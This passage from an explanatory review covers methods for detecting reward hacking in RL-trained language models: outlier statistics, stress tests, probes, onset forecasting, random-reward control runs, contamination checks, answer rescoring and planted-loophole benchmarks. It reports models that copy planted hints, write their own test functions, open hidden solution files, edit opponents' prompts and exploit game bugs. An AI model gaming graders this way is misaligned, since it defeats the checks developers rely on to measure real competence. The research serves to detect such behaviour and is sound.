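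Ba and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to compare the current images with examples of each reward model's hacks. On 200 samples, three such vision-language models agreed with human experts between 84% and 90.5% of the time. This method identifies the faulty reward model, but only if the developer has already collected examples of its failures. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, which the researchers run every 100 steps. If the best vision-language model were wrong about healthy images 9.5% of the time, with independent errors, eight checks would give at least one false alarm with probability 55%. Each false alarm would remove a sound reward model and send training back to an earlier checkpoint.

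### Outliers in a reward model's representation

If the reward alone is not informative enough, a developer can look at the reward model's internal representation of each response. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping only what predicts human preferences. They found that the representations of hacked responses tended to lie far from those of responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

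They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the representation of a response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations before reinforcement learning. The distance takes into account how much the representations normally vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean along the first dimension has a distance of 2, which is unremarkable, but a response only 1 unit away along the second has a distance of 10.

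If the original representations follow a $d$-dimensional normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would be at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag a response if this probability is below 1%, and their alarm statistic is the share of responses flagged. In the two-dimensional example, the cutoff is a distance of 3.03.

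The alarm should therefore flag about 1% of an ordinary policy's responses. The true baseline may be higher, because the researchers first discard the most extreme original responses so that the rest are closer to a normal distribution. Discarding them shrinks the covariance, which makes new responses look further from the center. A developer would do better to measure the flagged share on fresh responses from the starting policy than to assume 1%.

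With ordinary reward models, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Outliers appeared at the same time, but this is weak evidence that the statistic detects hacking, because the statistic counts outliers. Better evidence is that responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the others, and that policies trained with ordinary reward models had falling win rates against the starting policy late in training.

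The GPT-4 check covered known problems such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the point. A new kind of exploit might not resemble any of these, and it might not be an outlier. A real improvement could also move responses away from where they started. The measure is close to the unfamiliarity estimate described with reward-model ensembles, and it also depends on what the reward model has learned to represent. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking, so a developer can't apply the formula to just any reward model.

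### Changing the output and scoring it again

Another kind of detector makes controlled changes to an output and measures how its score responds, as in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026). If changing only the formatting moves the score a lot, the policy may be exploiting the evaluator. The gains are more likely to be real if the score depends mainly on the content.

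With CHERRL's self-praise bias, for example, deleting the self-praise from a response would lower its score by 0.5 without changing the answer. Renaming the trains in the puzzle likewise lowers the lister's score without changing the puzzle's content. In both cases, the tester has to know which features shouldn't matter and make sure the change leaves the content intact.

In 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments, 78.4% of the episodes the method flagged were hacks (precision), and it flagged 81.7% of the hacks (recall). On four language-model tasks, precision was 74.2% and recall was 78.6%.

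The first pair of precision and recall figures is hard to interpret, because an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives exactly the same figures on the same number of labelled episodes for a different method. That method combined six detectors, and two of them compared the proxy reward with the true objective, which a developer usually can't measure during training.

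Precision also depends on how common hacking is in the test set. If half of the labelled episodes were hacks, a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% imply that the detector flags about 22% of the episodes that were not hacks. If only 5% of the episodes in a real run were hacks, the same detector would have a precision of 16%, so five out of six alarms would be false.

### Probes and plain output checks

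A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Probes could in principle reveal an exploit that the outputs hide, but a simple check of the outputs may work just as well. In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on arithmetic with a grader deliberately built to accept a particular wrong answer, which also appeared in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

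A probe on the activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right 100% of the time. Before the model started writing its answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance.

This was a single run of a very small model with an unusually obvious exploit, so it provides little evidence about subtler exploits. It does suggest trying a simple check first, but someone can write such a check only once they know what the exploit looks like. This is also the main limitation of the text-matching rules in CHERRL.

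### Forecasting the onset before training

A developer who knows about an exploit but can't remove it may be able to predict when the model will come to rely on it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs for this purpose. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using 33 recipes that differed in settings such as the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. In most runs, a flaw let the model write its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the others, the model could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt.

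They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Onset in CHERRL could come much earlier, with only 16% of responses earning the bonus. The choice of definition matters more when the exploit spreads slowly. In CHERRL's run with the word bias on medical questions, the share of responses with the shortcut rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, but in the format run it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

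Deng and colleagues found that a model's hacking rate before training does not reliably predict how soon hacking will take over. A policy with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach the onset, and the same starting policy could reach it at very different times under different training recipes. More rollouts per problem brought the onset forward, probably because they make it easier to discover a rare exploit. If one rollout in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders did.

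The onset of hacking varied considerably even between runs with the same recipe. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more, the error averaged 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 45%. An alarm tested on a single hacked run could therefore look early or late by chance.

SimHack, their simulator, tries to predict the whole distribution of onsets. For each problem, it tracks the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step draws rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them, roughly as

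$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities for all problems and $B_t$ the results of the simulated rollouts. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\beta$ lets a success on one problem change behaviour on others. (The working version applies the update to log-odds.) The simulator learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real runs of a smaller model.

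After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the onsets for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulator can predict more accurately than real runs of the same recipe because it produces 100 simulated runs per recipe, so its predictions contain much less sampling noise than a median of five runs. For one recipe, both methods had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%, still lower than the 26.9% from real runs. The ten small runs use about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method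 saves computing time when there are several recipes to compare.

The researchers also used SimHack to choose the order of the problems. With four orders that it rated well, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones, and accuracy before the onset was slightly better. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from using the simulator, since people had designed the candidate orders to delay hacking. A later onset helps only if training ends before it.

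A developer could use a forecast to decide when to start checking outputs more closely. The early end of the distribution matters more here than the median, because a check scheduled for the median onset would come too late in half of all runs. SimHack's advantage is much smaller at the early end. Its average loss in predicting the step by which 20% of runs have been taken over was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs. Because the simulator learns from rollouts already labelled as hacks, it can only forecast exploits that the developer knows how to detect.

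## Confirming competence with control runs and fresh tasks

An alarm or a forecast only gives a developer a reason to look more closely. The next step is to change the reward, the tasks or the grader and check whether the score stays high. This is worth doing even when every statistic looks healthy, because training can raise a model's score using a reward that contains no information about the task.

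### Random and wrong rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with GRPO and changed only the rule for assigning rewards. The untrained model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. The gains are in percentage points:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | 29.1 | 15.3 |
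| Wrong label | Matching a wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Assigning rewards by coin flip produced 74% of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. Right answers missed the reward as often as they got it, so GRPO pushed them down as often as up. The share of rewarded rollouts that were right therefore doesn't explain the gain.

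The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with random and wrong-label rewards. It also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Recalled answers

Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, since MATH-500 is older than the Qwen models. The table shows the share of questions that each of two models completed word for word from the first 60%, in the truncated-question test from *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

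| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Llama's results are a useful control because some questions have endings that a model could guess. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2%.

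The model had clearly memorised many of the older questions, but it's less clear that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards. To test this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, results were unstable and showed little or no gain. When wrong answers were rewarded, performance collapsed.

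However, the fresh problems also differed from MATH-500 in their answers, which often ran to many decimal places. An exact match was almost impossible, so the correct-reward run needed partial credit for close answers. Random rewards may have failed simply because the task was too hard for the model. Chen and colleagues, who ran the coin-flip experiments on entropy, found something similar with past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first.

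*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looked for the mechanism inside the model. It measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of question and answer. Llama's perplexity rose on both. The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the new correct answers. They traced the trigger to layers 18–20, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons raised or lowered performance on the contaminated questions.

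This is good causal evidence about where the gain comes from, but weaker evidence that the model is recalling memorized answers. The study treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model had never seen but learned to answer in a better format or by a better method. Minerva is also puzzling, because the study reports that it was one of the two benchmarks with the largest shifts, yet Qwen could complete only one of its 272 questions from the first 60% of the text. The model may have seen the same problems worded differently, or something besides recall may have raised the score.

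### Habits and formatting

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that training makes the model use a good existing method more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of these solutions and in only 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each style stayed the same, the switch would raise the overall score to

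$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%$$

This is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. The calculation is rough because the model may have been using code on the easier problems.

An experiment without training supports the explanation. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points, to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the wrong-label reward still improved its score on MATH-500.

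Some of the gain also comes from formatting. The format reward alone produced nearly half as much gain as correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template made the untrained Qwen models score much worse, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. An easy control is therefore to give the starting model a better prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an essay that reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

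### Why some models respond to coin flips

Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping rule favours responses the model was already likely to produce. Chen and colleagues dispute this, because clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and accuracy often improved with clipping turned off. They also saw gains outside the Qwen family. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable.

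They argue instead that strong models have less to lose. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, coin flips reduce the total centred reward of the correct ones, compared with accurate grading, by an average of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the loss is 1.75 when 14 rollouts are correct and 4 when 8 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so by this measure a very weak model would be as safe as a strong one. The loss equals the entire signal accurate grading would have provided. The formula may help explain why strong models are more stable, but not why their accuracy rises.

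Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on freshly generated word problems. They trained two neighbouring checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times with rollouts from each checkpoint. The later checkpoint gained more on average in both cases (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). The response to random rewards therefore depends on the model itself as well as on how many of its rollouts are correct.

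In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%. These prompts contained no problem to solve, so the model probably learned to use abilities it already had, or just to present its answers better. The test problems were new, so recall of specific answers can't explain the gain.

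*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are compatible, and I suspect recall, formatting and existing habits all contributed to the MATH-500 results.

### Subtracting a control run

A developer can use a random-reward run as a control even without knowing why it works. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the calculation is

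$$29.1 - 21.4 = 7.7 \text{ points}$$

Both gains start from the same score, so the difference between them is the gap between the two final scores (78.5% and 70.8%). A badly chosen prompt can make the starting score too low, but this doesn't affect the difference.

The 7.7 points estimate how much accurate rewards improved this model's MATH-500 score beyond what random rewards did, with the same data and number of steps. They don't estimate how much skill it gained, for several reasons:

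- Some of the 21.4 points may be competence. If random rewards lead a model to choose a working method more often, it may also solve more new problems.
- Some of the 7.7 points may be recall, because accurate rewards reinforce a memorised answer whenever it appears.
- If the training grader has a flaw, the real run learns to exploit it and the random run usually doesn't. The gain from hacking then ends up in the difference, so the developer should score both runs with a better grader.
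- The two runs may improve in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

The result also depends on the choice of control. Subtracting the format-reward run instead leaves 15.3 points, and that run is the better control if the developer only wants to remove gains from formatting.

The difference is also uncertain. With 500 questions, its standard error is about 2.7 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 13 points. This interval excludes variation between training runs, which can be much larger. At one of Mao and colleagues' checkpoints, which started at 13.5%, four of eight random-reward runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The reported average implies that the other four averaged about 8–17%. A developer with only one control run might have subtracted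 50 points or nothing, depending on which run it was.

Sometimes the result is clear anyway. For the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of main pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy on the fresh problems by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards raised it by 4.3, so almost all of the gain depended on accurate rewards.

### Changing the tasks or the grader

Other checks leave the trained policy alone and change how the developer tests it.

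| Change | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks from a generator | Recall | An exploit that works on every task |
| Old problems with new numbers | Recall of particular answers | Recall of a solution method |
| Old problems in new words | Dependence on familiar phrasing | An answer recalled under any wording |
| A different way of finding the final answer | Formatting | Bad reasoning |
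| A stronger grader | Reward hacking | Flaws that both graders share |
| Closing a known loophole | Reliance on that loophole | Loopholes nobody has found |

New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so it's important to test the starting model on them too. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 80% on the old tasks and from 40% to 68% on the new ones. The trained model scores 12 points lower on the new tasks, but it gained almost as much there (28 points, compared with 30), so there is little sign of memorisation.

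Changing a problem's numbers and changing its wording can give different results. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, stayed accurate on benchmark problems with new numbers, where recalled answers would have been wrong. But when they retold problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have learned a general method that familiar phrasing triggers, though the evidence for this is a handful of examples.

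The check that takes the least work reuses outputs that the developer has already saved. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Scoring programs typically look for the final answer inside a box. On one science question, both the base model and the trained model correctly answered B, but only the trained model put B in a box, so only it received credit.

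On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points. A program that could find the answer in either place measured a gain of 9.8 points from the same outputs, so 68% of the original gain came from formatting. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 77% when measured by language models that read the responses independently.

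The figure doesn't apply to every model. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Lyu also applied several of the programs to benchmarks their developers hadn't used them for, so the result doesn't imply that published gains are inflated by 82%. It does show that a developer should rescore saved outputs before concluding that training on mathematics improved other abilities.

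If the flaw is in what the grader accepts, a different answer-finder can't detect hacking, so the developer has to close the loophole, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains. Suppose a policy scores 90% with a loophole open and 55% with it closed, and the starting model scores 50% with it closed. The real gain is about 5 points, or more if the policy still tries the exploit and never attempts the task properly. Training the policy a little further with the loophole closed would help distinguish these cases, although the policy might also learn the task during that training.

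### Environments with planted loopholes

A developer can also plant a loophole and see whether a model uses it, much as CHERRL's designers planted a bias in its judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this for a collection of text games, released as Hack-Verifiable TextArena. While playing a game, the model has access to a simulated file system with opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file with the solution, game code with a bug, or the opponent's private instructions. The program records a hack whenever the model reads a forbidden file, edits the opponent's prompt or exploits the bug, so no judge is needed.

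The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, in sequences of three. On average, models hacked in 17.2% of sequences. The rate was 34.8% for the bugs but 12.7% for the hidden solutions, and models differed a lot in which loopholes they used. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs 28% of the time. Passing a test with one loophole is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit others.

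Hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, and forbidding it reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, models often took several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A short or easy test could therefore miss this behaviour.

Roth and colleagues also measure ability by how often models win the games in which they don't hack. I think this can overstate competence. Suppose a model wins 80% of easy games and 20% of hard ones when it plays honestly, but hacks every hard game. Its win rate in the games it doesn't hack is 80%, but if the loopholes were closed, it would win only half of an even mix of easy and hard games.

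*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the loopholes in the data instead. Agents build models to predict a number or a label from a table, and try to improve their score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the loopholes shows whether the improvement is real.

In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and its target is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

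Here $x$ holds the row's features and $b_e$ is an offset specific to entity $e$. The features account for about 40% of the variance in the target, the offset for another 40% and the noise for the rest. The offset can't be predicted from the features, but the same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can look it up. Looking it up improves the public score but fails on the hidden set, where all the entities are new.

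Two language models judged that seven agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of their runs. A prompt warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and hidden scores was 25 points in hacked runs and 0.5 points in the others. But the judges could see the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

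Agents logged each experiment and marked it "keep" if they accepted the change, normally because it had improved the public score. The study also found that hacked runs tended to have more "keep" entries, which may be a warning sign. The number of these entries separated hacked runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.759 (95% interval 0.672 to 0.836), comparing only runs with the same agent, type of task, amount of data and prompt.

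The count is useful for deciding which runs to check first, but it is too weak to identify hacking by itself, because an honest agent that makes steady progress also accepts many changes. Agents also kept their logs differently, and the judges could read those logs, which may have influenced their verdicts. A hidden test set is much better evidence when one is available.

### Cost and small test sets

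These checks require very different amounts of computation. Rescoring saved outputs takes almost none, and testing on fresh or truncated questions requires only generating new responses. A control run takes as much computation as the original training run, and running several seeds multiplies that. Using a smaller model for the control is risky because Shao and colleagues found that smaller models tended to benefit less from random rewards. Stopping the control early is also risky because gains from random rewards appeared more slowly than gains from the other rewards.

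Fresh questions are often scarce. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points on the 30 questions of one year's AIME, 5 points on 100 questions and 2.2 points on 500. In Shao and colleagues' AIME 2024 results, the gap between correct and random rewards was 5.1 points, or about one and a half questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise from the policy but doesn't make the 30 questions more representative.

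To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models near 50% accuracy, a developer would need about 1,570 questions per model if the two answered separate sets. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on 15% of them, about 460 are enough. A generator can easily supply that many, but only for the kinds of problem it can produce.

A small test set also becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to choose between models. In one BaitBench task, the labels are coin flips, so no method can truly beat 50%, and the smallest version has just 20 public test rows. A random set of predictions gets at least 15 of them right (75%) about 2% of the time. If an agent tries 50 independent sets and keeps the best, it has a 65% chance of scoring that high. A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints on a 30-question benchmark can get an inflated score in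 the same way. As with prompts picked from the log, the remedy is to measure the chosen checkpoint on a separate set.
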